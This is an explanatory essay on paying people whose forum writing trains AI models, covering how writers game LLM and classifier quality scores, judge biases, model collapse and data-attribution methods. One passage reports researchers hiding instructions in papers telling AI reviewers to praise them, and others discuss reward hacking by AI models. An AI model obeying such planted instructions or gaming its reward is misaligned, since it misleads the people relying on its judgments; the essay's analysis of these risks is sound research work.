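Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish improvement from gaming and ask when a scoring rule can bring about improvement. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. Cheating or copying is therefore the fastest way to raise either score alone. But if the two scores are added with equal weight, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so even a student who cares only about the grade will study.

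Kleinberg and Raghavan's general test is whether people can replace useful effort with tricks, do at least as well on every measure, and have time left over. Replacing an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the student saves no time. Replacing an hour of substance in the forum example takes only 40 minutes of restyling, which leaves the writer 20 minutes to raise her score further. They prove that in such a case, no rule that is based on that score and never punishes a higher one will get her to work on substance. Bigger payments, bonuses and thresholds all fail, so the forum has to change what it measures.

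Suppose the score also includes a second measure, the number of readers who confirm that the fix worked. An hour of substance adds 1 to each measure. An hour of restyling still adds 1.5 to the judge's grade, and an hour spent asking friends for false confirmations adds 1.5 to the second measure. If each measure counts for half the score, substance now earns 1 an hour and each trick earns 0.75. The writer spends all ten hours on substance, and the post is worth 10 to readers instead of 1. Substance still earns the most as long as each measure's weight is between a third and two thirds.

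Each measure alone rewards gaming more than honest work, but together they reward honest work most. This is a serious objection to the idea that every score must fail. Combining the measures can also be simple. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any scoring rule works without ever lowering the score for better results, a weighted sum works too.

Combining measures helps only if gaming each one requires a different trick. A second LLM judge that also favors headings would be useless, because an hour of restyling would raise both grades. The tricks must also not raise scores too quickly. Suppose an hour of substantive work adds one point to each measure, and an hour of either trick adds 2.5 points to its own measure. A writer could then match the hour of substantive work with 24 minutes on each trick, or 48 minutes in total, so no weighting of the measures would help.

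Wang and Huang (2026) seem to contradict this result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI models and prove that a model will always put too little effort into qualities that its reward leaves out. They conclude that reward hacking is structural and that no fix will remove it. However, they assume that each unit of effort improves only one quality, whereas in the classroom studying is worthwhile because it improves two grades at once. Their conclusion therefore applies less to writing when careful work improves several measures, as it often does for something like a database fix. An essay on ethics is a harder case, because readers can't confirm that it worked.

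Kleinberg and Raghavan also make strong assumptions. Everyone in their model has the same abilities, the evaluator knows how much each hour of effort adds to the score, and people choose perfectly. On a real forum, people who polish their prose quickly might need different scoring weights from people who do it slowly. Writers may also be wrong about what the judge rewards. User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) support the idea that people misjudge how much each feature counts and so put too much or too little effort into it. The paper's theory shows that such mistakes can help or hurt the scorer. A writer who overestimates how much an LLM rewards evidence, for example, will do more research than the reward justifies.

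The ten-hour example simplifies by assuming that substance and restyling compete for a fixed amount of time. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) instead lets creators choose their total effort, and users ignore anything that annoys them more than it pleases them. A creator who adds clickbait therefore has to add quality as well to keep the audience. Quality and gaming rise together in this model, and the paper reports the same pattern in Twitter data. Making clickbait harder to produce can even lower average quality, because creators who use less of it need less quality to make up for it. Although quality rises with clickbait, users can still end up worse off than if the platform had recommended posts at random. The pressure to add quality also depends on readers being able to leave. A quality filter scores every text it receives, so people who write only for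 a training set don't face that pressure.

### When the scorer learns from its own winners

Scorers need updating, and recent posts that did well are an obvious source of new examples. A filter like DCLM's scores a text by whether it looks more like good examples or ordinary web pages. Suppose a developer adds the recent posts to the good examples. If writers have learned to restyle their posts to score higher, the good examples now include more restyled posts, so the next filter scores that style higher and writers have more reason to use it. The effect weakens if the style also spreads through the ordinary web pages.

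*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they later learn from. Developers usually respond by retraining on the new data, which changes people's behaviour again. If people react only mildly to each change and the training problem is mathematically well behaved, this process settles at a stable point. For a scorer, this means that retraining on the posts it has brought about produces the same scorer. If either condition fails, the process may never settle. There may be no single stable model when people respond strongly, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

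Stability means only that the scorer predicts well given how people currently write. Another scorer might predict better once writers have adapted to it. A forum cannot tell from either fact whether the posts are good.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful about strong responses. In the simplest version of his model, the outcome that the next scorer learns from is a mixture:

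next score = α × quality + β × current score

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, as when a click depends 10 per cent on a post's quality and 90 per cent on where the site ranks it. A post with a quality of 10 starts with a score of 50. Retraining lowers the score to 46, then 42.4, and eventually to 10. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so removing 90 per cent of it takes 22 rounds. If β is 1 or more, the scores grow without limit unless the developer shrinks them at every round. With enough shrinking, the posts still end up in the right order, but their scores no longer match their quality, which is a problem for a forum that pays by the point.

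All this depends on α being above zero. If each new scorer learns only from the previous scorer's choices, retraining won't move it back towards quality. "Quality" here means whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the scorer, so if voters like headings for their own sake, repeated retraining will converge on a scorer that rewards headings as well as quality.

Restyling also violates an assumption in the simplest version of the result, that posts with the same visible features stay equally good. Once everyone adds headings, posts with headings are on average worse than they used to be. Hardt extends the result to cases where the relationship between features and quality changes over time. If the new relationship settles down, retraining can follow it, but only if someone keeps judging new posts independently of the old score.

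He finds the same pattern for language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If each round's data is 80 per cent text from the previous model and 20 per cent fresh human text, about 11 per cent of the original gap between the model and the human text remains after ten rounds. Fresh human text can close the gap only if the model has not influenced it, and paying people for high scores influences what they write.

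### Writers and models under the same judge

AI developers know this problem from training chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, a second model called a reward model grades them, and training adjusts the chatbot towards higher grades. The programmer who learns that headings earn her an 8 is in much the same position, but three differences affect how far the comparison holds.

Writers want other things besides a high score. Wang and Huang allow for this even in AI models by splitting the weight between the evaluation and the goal behind it. Applied to the ten-hour example, an hour of substance is always worth 1 to the writer, because it adds 1 to both the score and the readers' benefit. If she gives the score a weight of λ and her readers the rest, an hour of restyling is worth

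1.5λ + 0.1(1 − λ) = 0.1 + 1.4λ

This exceeds 1 only when λ is above about 0.64, so a writer who cares equally about her score and her readers would still do honest work. But the reward itself can raise λ, because payment can weaken people's other reasons for contributing. Unlike a chatbot in training, writers can also quit.

People are also slower than a chatbot in training to learn what earns a high score, which gives the score some protection against gaming. The chatbot can produce a huge number of graded answers, while a forum member may post twice a month and never find out why one post got a 7 and another an 8. A tool that grades drafts before they are posted, like the writing assistant for the Effective Altruism Forum, removes much of this protection because a writer can try ten versions in an afternoon. Experiments on automatically graded writing give some idea of how people use such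 feedback.

Finally, writers copy one another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the models of 2022 as probably incapable of deliberately manipulating their graders, but people have always been able to, and only one of them needs to find a trick that works. If a forum displays its top-scoring posts, other writers can imitate whatever those posts have in common. A score that worked for a year while writers learned slowly could then fail within weeks.

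## What happens to writing when an AI grades it?

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested how far style alone can raise a score. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrote 100,000 random pages from the FineWeb collection to look like Wikipedia articles. Its instructions were to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10 per cent of the original length. Three quality filters, FineWeb-Edu's and two from Nvidia, then scored both versions on a scale of roughly 0 to 5.

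| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that reached 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages whose originals scored 2 or lower. The paper's abstract gives the share for FineWeb-Edu as about 7 per cent, not 6. A developer cares more about how many pages cross the threshold than about the average gain of 0.3 or 0.4 points. FineWeb-Edu's filter normally keeps about 9 per cent of the text it processes, so another six or seven pages in every hundred would enlarge the training set by well over half, if few pages fell below the threshold.

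The score for a review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the model replaced the reviewer's "I" with "the user". The score for an invitation to reply to a haiku went from about zero to 1.79. The score for a classroom exercise on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

Some of the increase may be deserved. The FineWeb-Edu rubric gives credit for coherent writing, and developers have used Wikipedia-style rewriting to improve weak training data. But rewriting the tea review did not make it more useful to a school. In books and literature, one of the 26 subject areas where average scores rose, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median of the originals.

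The small filters cause only part of the problem. On a sample of the pages whose scores had changed most, an LLM's own grades were already 0.77 points higher than people's.

A model did all the rewriting in this test. The test shows that a single prompt can raise a page's score, but not that people would make the effort to use one.

### When people know that an AI is judging

People adjust to an AI judge before it gives them any feedback. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom were applying, or imagining they were applying, for a job, a college place or a research pool. Participants who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a person.

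In one of the studies, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. They averaged 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Expecting an AI assessor therefore raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a human one. If an employer took only candidates above 6, the researchers estimate, 27 per cent of the participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The cut-off is arbitrary, but others gave similar results.

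Participants described themselves differently to an AI because of what they believed it was good at. When they first wrote down why the algorithm might be good at the opposite, they described themselves much as they would to a human assessor. Knowing that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. A forum member might likewise cut a useful anecdote because she assumes that AI gives higher scores for facts, whatever the judge actually rewards. However, these studies measured how people describe themselves, and most of the differences were small.

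For the experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, a task that AI developers also pay for when they need training data. Half the participants expected ChatGPT to grade the captions and half expected a graduate student to. For both groups, the criteria were that a caption should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption in the top 30 per cent for its picture earned a dollar.

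Participants who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones (251 characters on average, against 229 in the other group) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). They pasted text into 20.1 per cent of their captions, against 10.4 per cent. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, such as a chatbot.

ChatGPT and three human graders then marked all the captions out of 9. ChatGPT gave captions written for it an average of 6.05, lower than the 6.32 it gave captions written for a person. The human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, by 5.07 to 4.97. Longer captions scored higher, by about one point per 100 characters with the human graders and half a point with ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which added about 0.22 points to their human scores. At equal length, the human graders would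 have scored them about 0.12 points below the captions written for a person.

Almog and colleagues conclude that, after adjusting for length, quality falls when an AI does the grading. That conclusion is debatable, because the task was to describe pictures and a longer caption usually describes more of the picture. The doubling in pasted text does not depend on whether one adjusts for length. Participants said that a high score from a human would make them happier than one from ChatGPT (4.41 versus 4.09 on a five-point scale), which may explain why they made more effort for a human. A company may still prefer the AI, because grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming and running it, while the human graders cost $6,480.

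### What students learned from automatic graders

Schools and testing companies have used automatic graders for much longer than AI developers have used quality filters. One of the best-known is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service uses for exams such as the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It measures features such as the length and rarity of words, then adds them up using weights chosen to match human graders' marks as closely as possible.

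*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how easily writers can fake such features. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. One essay includes the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". All 38 BABEL essays that Perelman submitted to a GRE practice site scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top mark. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit.

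ETS responded with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that it distinguished BABEL essays from honest ones with 100 per cent accuracy. Real candidates almost never hand in gibberish. The detector flagged only 76 of 434,656 real submissions, and human experts had already given all 76 the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

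Perelman agrees that no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room, and says the detector solves a problem that does not exist. He worries that coaching teaches students to pad their essays and memorise long, rare words. ETS researchers found that e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. One explanation they considered was that coaching schools there have students memorise long passages, which human graders can recognise as off topic but e-rater cannot.

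Small tricks worked less well. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 per cent of the essays kept the same score. A student who only swaps a few words will therefore usually gain nothing, but a coached student may gain something. Nobody has measured how much of the Chinese gap comes from coaching.

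Pupils who see their grades immediately can find much better tricks. In 2020 a 12-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 per cent for his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform, less than a second after he submitted his answers, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*. His mother experimented and found that two full sentences followed by a string of possible keywords earned full marks every time. He reached an A+ "without learning a thing", she wrote in a post that The Independent quoted. Other pupils copied the question into the answer box, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. These are press reports about one platform, and short answers made up only a small part of its coursework. Still, within days one parent beat a grader used in thousands of schools,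 and her post showed everyone else how to do the same.

Language models are harder to fool in these ways. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), duplicating the text of a response slightly lowered the score from an LLM-based grader, and adding stock phrases raised it very little. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models pad their answers, offer several answers at once, or contradict themselves after starting with the correct one. These tactics generally didn't fool LLMs that compared the answers with a reference answer, especially if the LLMs could only mark an answer right or wrong. But this kind of grading requires a reference answer, and a forum post about a newly discovered bug is valuable because nobody has written one yet.

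Length can still affect an LLM's grades when it grades without a reference answer. In the field experiment *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an LLM gave lower grades to documents by pairs who had to follow a set procedure for working with AI than to documents by pairs who used AI as they liked. Adjusting for word count removed a third of the difference.

LLM judges also have a weakness that e-rater lacks, because they read their instructions and the text they are grading in the same way, as words. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had used white or tiny type to hide messages in their papers telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable review. A human would not notice the message, but a program that extracts the text would pass it on to the model. Some of the researchers defended the messages as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The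 messages show that people will try this, but they are little evidence of how often it works.

A forum could remove invisible text before grading, though writers could also put instructions to the grader in plain sight. A small filter like FineWeb-Edu's cannot follow instructions, so hidden messages would affect it only if they had changed the LLM-assigned grades it was trained on.

### Letting a chatbot do the writing

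The Edgenuity trick still required a pupil to write two sentences, but a forum member with a chatbot need not write anything. Suppose the forum pays ten cents a point, and a programmer earns 80 cents by spending an hour testing a fix and writing an answer that scores 8. In the same hour she could have a chatbot produce 12 answers, and if they score 7 each, she earns $8.40. Even if moderators remove half of them, she makes $4.20. Doubling the pay per point would double her earnings from either method, so honest work would be no more competitive.

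An AI judge may also favor text written by a chatbot. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had LLMs write their own versions. The same or other LLMs then read both texts and chose which product or film to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. Human judges faced the same choices without knowing who had written each text.

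| Item | AI version's author | LLMs choosing the AI version | Humans choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human figures matter because AI-written text might be better. People also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, so the LLMs' preference for them was partly justified. Their preference for AI-written product descriptions was clearly not justified by the human judges' standards. But there were only 13 judges, all research assistants, and Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary.

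Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have responded to something other than AI authorship. This matters for explaining the bias, but a human writer whose work loses to a chatbot's is at a disadvantage whatever the cause.

A writer who wants to exploit the bias may not need to use the same chatbot that does the grading. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the same experiments, in which five models judged one another's texts and their own. After adjusting for how much the judges as a group liked each model's writing and how much each judge favoured AI text in general, the paper found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. The model that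 wrote a text was the judge that liked it most in only 4 of 15 cases.

The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage but could have missed a three-point one. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the answer affects his business, but anyone can recompute his figures from public data. He also cites later studies that found a judge favouring models from its own family by 3 to 12 points.

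When an LLM screens applicants, they could gain a lot by writing with the same LLM. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and had several LLMs rewrite only the opening summary. When the models compared summaries, most strongly preferred their own to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same LLM as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

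This seems to conflict with Żatuchin's result, but a model that prefers its own summary to a person's may favour AI writing in general. Xu and colleagues also compared models with one another, with mixed results. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own summaries over those of Meta's Llama 3.3, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. The evidence so far suggests that most of a writer's gain comes from using any good chatbot, with perhaps a little more from using the same model as the judge.

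Employers can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues told the judge to ignore where a résumé came from, or had it vote with smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the preference for AI over human summaries by 17 to 63 per cent, depending on the model. A forum could use the same methods, but even the largest reduction would leave more than a third of the bias. All the models in these preference experiments date from before 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

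People can use a chatbot without making their contributions worse. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who were allowed to use AI while learning about an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay on it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test afterwards. The gain was still there a week later, while the quality of their essays changed little. Similarly, a programmer who runs a chatbot's fix on a real database and reports what happened adds information the chatbot lacked. If the programmer posts the fix untested, the AI developer mostly gets its own model's output back, perhaps with a high quality score.

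### What this does to the training data

When many writers try to please the same grader, their texts become more alike. Perelman recalls a batch of student essays from Brooklyn College, described in 1983, in which paragraph after paragraph used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order. Human graders saw at once that the students had been coached, but he thinks a machine would have rewarded them.

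Chatbots can have a similar effect on content. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas higher on average, but those stories were also more alike. Scoring one story at a time would capture the improvement but not the loss of variety. Xu and colleagues warn that the style LLMs favour could similarly become entrenched among job applicants.

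A filter then adds to the imbalance. Suppose half the pages on the web are in their authors' own style and half have been through a chatbot. If the filter keeps 9 per cent of the first half and 15 per cent of the second, roughly the shares that the Wikipedia-style test suggests, the chatbot's half would make up 15/24, or about 63 per cent, of the training set. These pages might still contain facts that people discovered, but if a chatbot wrote them from scratch, the next model would be trained mainly on an earlier model's output.

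Repeatedly training new models on the output of earlier ones can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of what the previous one had learned, starting with rare things. Suppose one post in every 1,000 mentions an unusual bug, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new posts. The chance that none of them mentions the bug is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens and the next model learns only from those posts, the bug is lost permanently. Real models also make errors, which later models learn.

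In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset alone, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits. When they kept a random tenth of the original human text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

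Keeping all the earlier data works better still. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding new AI-generated data to everything that came before. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they worked out how the error grows. If E is the error of the first model, which learns only from real data, then after n rounds

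error with replacement = n × E

error with accumulation = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten rounds, replacing the old data with AI text gives an error of 10E, while adding AI text to the old data gives about 1.55E. When the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64E, however many rounds follow. In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, performance also got worse when AI text replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

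Complete collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep the human text they already have. Their filters could undermine this protection by discarding old human pages in favour of polished new ones, but developers can prevent that by reserving a share of the training set for text from before 2022. But an archive of old text won't contain an account of a bug in last week's software release. Developers need somebody to run the software and write down what happened. Under the forum's pay scale, that person would have earned more by getting 12 answers from a chatbot.

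## How is one contributor's value to a model calculated, and who can manipulate the result?

A forum could avoid giving the highest pay to untested chatbot answers by basing pay on attribution scores instead of quality scores. Someone would then have to separate each contribution's effect on the model from the effects of millions of others.

The most direct method is leave-one-out. A developer trains one model on the whole dataset D and another on everything except contribution i, then compares how well the two perform. If V is performance on some chosen test, then

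value of i = V(D) − V(D without i)

Leave-one-out fails when people contribute the same information. Suppose A and B post the same answer, worth 10 to the model, and C posts a different one, worth 6. If the developer removes either A's or B's post, the model still learns the answer from the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 6, although the three posts together are worth 16.

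The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides up the whole 16. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) explains it with a jigsaw puzzle that is worth something only when finished. If people earn the value they add when they join, the person with the last piece gets everything, so everyone has a reason to hide a piece. The Shapley value instead averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Each piece comes last equally often, so all pieces earn the same.

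A, B and C can join in six orders. A adds 10 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its average is 5. B's average is also 5. C adds 6 in every order. The payments of 5, 5 and 6 add up to 16.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this rule to training data and called the result Data Shapley. With the constant that makes the payments add up to the total, their formula is

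value of i = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / N(S)

The sum runs over every set S of the other contributions, n is the number of contributions, and N(S) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. For A, the sum has four terms: 10 for the empty set, 0 for B alone, 10/2 for C alone, and 0 for B and C together. These add up to 15, and dividing by n = 3 again gives 5. Ghorbani and Zou prove that this is the only formula, apart from the choice of constant factor, that meets three fairness conditions. Data that never changes performance must get nothing, data with identical effects must get identical values, and the values data gets on separate tests must add up to its value on the tests combined.

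The number of sets doubles with every new contributor, so thirty contributors form more than a billion sets, and each set needs its own trained model. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders and stop partway through an order once further data hardly changes performance. This still takes many training runs, which was feasible because their models were small, such as one that predicted cancer from the records of 1,000 patients.

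In experiments, wrongly labelled examples had some of the lowest values, and removing low-value data improved the models. But a low value did not always mean bad data. When the researchers valued data from 22 British health centres by how much each centre's data helped predict colon cancer, Nottingham's value was clearly negative. The researchers suspect this is because age, the best predictor in the data as a whole, did not separate ill from healthy patients there.

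Ghorbani and Zou stress that a contribution's value holds only for a particular learning method, test and set of other data. A writer's old post could therefore lose value if somebody else posted the same answer or the developer changed the test.

Bax wanted to use Shapley values for a data dividend, a share of the profits that companies make from their users' data. He found quick ways to compute exact values for simple models, such as those that predict an outcome by counting what happened in similar past cases. Language models are too complex for these methods, so developers who want to value their training data have to estimate the Shapley values.

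### One person, several accounts

Even an exact Shapley value is easy to manipulate. Suppose A posts the same answer again under a second account. Three accounts then have the answer, and each comes first among them in a third of the orders, so each earns 3.33. A collects 6.67 from two accounts, and B drops from 5 to 3.33. With nine accounts, A would collect 9 and leave B with 1. The duplicates add nothing to the model and the total is still 16, so A's entire gain comes from B's share.

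If B had never posted, A would earn 10 with any number of accounts. The formula doesn't account for who wrote an answer first, so B could have copied A's post and still earned half its value.

In a false-name attack, one contributor poses as several to collect more. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show that the attack can work without copying. Suppose a model can learn to fix a bug only from A's two-part explanation together with B's error log, and that the fix is worth 1. Both people are indispensable, so each earns 1/2. If A posts the two parts under different names, three accounts are indispensable and each earns 1/3, which gives A 2/3.

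They derive an impossibility theorem from this example: no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by opening more accounts. A forum can avoid this conflict either by finding out who owns the accounts or by no longer paying exact Shapley values.

The forum can solve this problem if it knows who owns each account. Bax describes Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for groups that join together. If the forum treats A's two accounts as one group, the group comes before B half the time and earns 5, the same as A earned with one account.

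Changing the formula helps less. The Banzhaf value averages what a contribution adds to every possible set of the others, giving each set equal weight. In the example with identical answers, A receives 5 with one account and 2.5 for each of two, so splitting gains A nothing. But B still drops from 5 to 2.5, and the payments add up to 13.5. If the forum scales them up to spend the full 16, A receives 5.93 and profits from the second account. Burnat and Davidson similarly warn that scaling can make splitting profitable again.

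The proposed remedy is to pay clusters of similar data instead of accounts. The forum links posts that are close copies of each other and treats each linked group as one cluster. It replaces the copies with a single representative, calculates the Shapley value of each cluster, and divides that value among the accounts in it.

The test used artificial data from eight contributors with 60 examples each. One contributor cheated, and the gain from cheating was measured as that person's total payment divided by what they would have earned by being honest, so 1 means cheating made no difference.

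| What the cheater does | Equal pay per example | Shapley, by account | Shapley, by cluster | Shapley, owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits data among three accounts | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Splits data and adds exact copies | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splits data and adds near copies | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering cut a copier's pay from 1.74 to 0.96 times what they would have earned honestly. It did not stop contributors who split their data across accounts into parts with nothing in common, because there was no similarity to detect. Knowing who owned the accounts stopped this. Equal pay per example also stopped it, but made copying profitable.

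The forum also has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies. A threshold that is too strict misses paraphrases, while one that is too lenient groups honest contributors together. With the most lenient setting that Burnat and Davidson tried on the artificial data, splitting yielded 1.84 times the honest amount, more than with no clustering at all. The right setting also differed between photographs and news articles, so each forum would need to find its own.

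Clustering doesn't settle the dispute between A and B either. All three copies of their answer form one cluster worth 10. If the forum divides that equally among the accounts, A collects 6.67 again. Burnat and Davidson recognise this weakness and prefer to divide by how many distinct pieces of data each account supplied, but here there is only one piece, and somebody has to decide whose it is. The forum could give all 10 to whoever posted first. Reposting would then earn nothing, but B would also get nothing, even if she had found the answer independently.

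### Estimating value without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every forum post. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate what would happen if a developer did. They rely on gradients. A text's gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Each number measures how quickly the model's error on that text changes when that parameter changes. If a forum post and one of the model's answers have similar gradients, learning from the post probably made the answer more likely. The usual formula is

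influence = (gradient of the answer) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the post)

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change with the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse corrects for how easily training moves the model in different directions.

Suppose a model had only two parameters and H made no difference. If the answer's gradient is (1, 2) and the post's is (3, 1), the influence is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A second post with the gradient (6, 2), which has the same direction but twice the length, scores 10. Texts that the model predicts badly tend to have longer gradients, so influence functions tend to give them higher scores.

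For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient for each text takes up 16 gigabytes. *TRAK* (2023) presents a method that shrinks gradients with random projection, which turns a long list of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving which lists are similar. The method worked on image classifiers and fairly small language models, but it treats the model as approximately linear, so its accuracy depends on how well that approximation fits.

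*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoGra, a method for larger models that shrinks the data inside each layer before the full gradient is computed. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this reduces the projection matrix from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte. The developer saves the shortened gradients once and can then compare them with any number of answers.

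Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text. An older method, EKFAC, would have taken 11,300 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to compare that text with 256 answers, and would have cost about $45,000 at the price they give. By their speed figures, LoGra would take about 59 hours to save the gradients and less than two to compare them with the answers, at a total cost of about $250. The saved gradients take up 3.5 terabytes and cost about $75 a month to store.

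Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If costs grew in proportion to the number of tokens, saving gradients for all of them would cost about $3.5 million, and storing those gradients would cost more than $1 million a month. The developer would have to start again for each new model.

Attribution has since come to require fewer computing resources. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress the saved gradients further, reducing storage by a factor of 2.3 to 20 compared with LoGra. They applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using only four chips, but their speed test covered just 512 short passages, or about 262,000 tokens. *Influcoder* (2026) still describes the computation needed to score every text as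 prohibitive for modern training sets, and instead trains a small model to imitate the rankings. Attribution is therefore practical for a forum's own archive or a fine-tuning set, but these tests were far smaller than a full training set, which has trillions of tokens.

### Are the estimates good enough to pay people?

The only sure way to check an estimate is to retrain the model, which is what the estimate was meant to avoid. Choe and colleagues did this with small models, up to 1,800 times. LoGra predicted the results slightly less accurately than EKFAC and clearly more accurately than the other methods they compared. For Llama 3, they could only read the top-ranked texts and check for a resemblance to the model's answer, which many of the texts had. For example, the top-ranked texts for an answer about a device for manipulating dreams included a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams.

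Some of the top-ranked texts for a weaker model, Pythia-1.4B, had no visible connection to its answer. Choe and colleagues suggest that the answers may have been too incoherent, that the billion tokens may have contained nothing relevant, or that gradients may capture features people cannot see. If the last explanation is right, a contributor who disputes a payment could not judge the payment by reading the texts.

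In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution is precise enough for royalties. They trained a music generator on the work of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one artist each time. They used this to measure each artist's actual effect on 200 generated pieces, then compared the results with estimates from EKFAC and D-TRAK, a relative of TRAK.

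EKFAC and D-TRAK ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A platform could correct for scale by dividing. For six artists under EKFAC and three under D-TRAK, however, higher estimates went with lower actual contributions, which would be harder to correct.

To decide how much of an artist's pay should depend on such estimates, Zhang and colleagues define

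informativeness = Cov(estimate, true contribution) / Var(estimate)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. With ordinary random noise, informativeness runs from 0 for a useless estimate to 1 for a perfect one. They divide it by the artist's aversion to risk to get a royalty rate, and a fixed fee makes up the rest.

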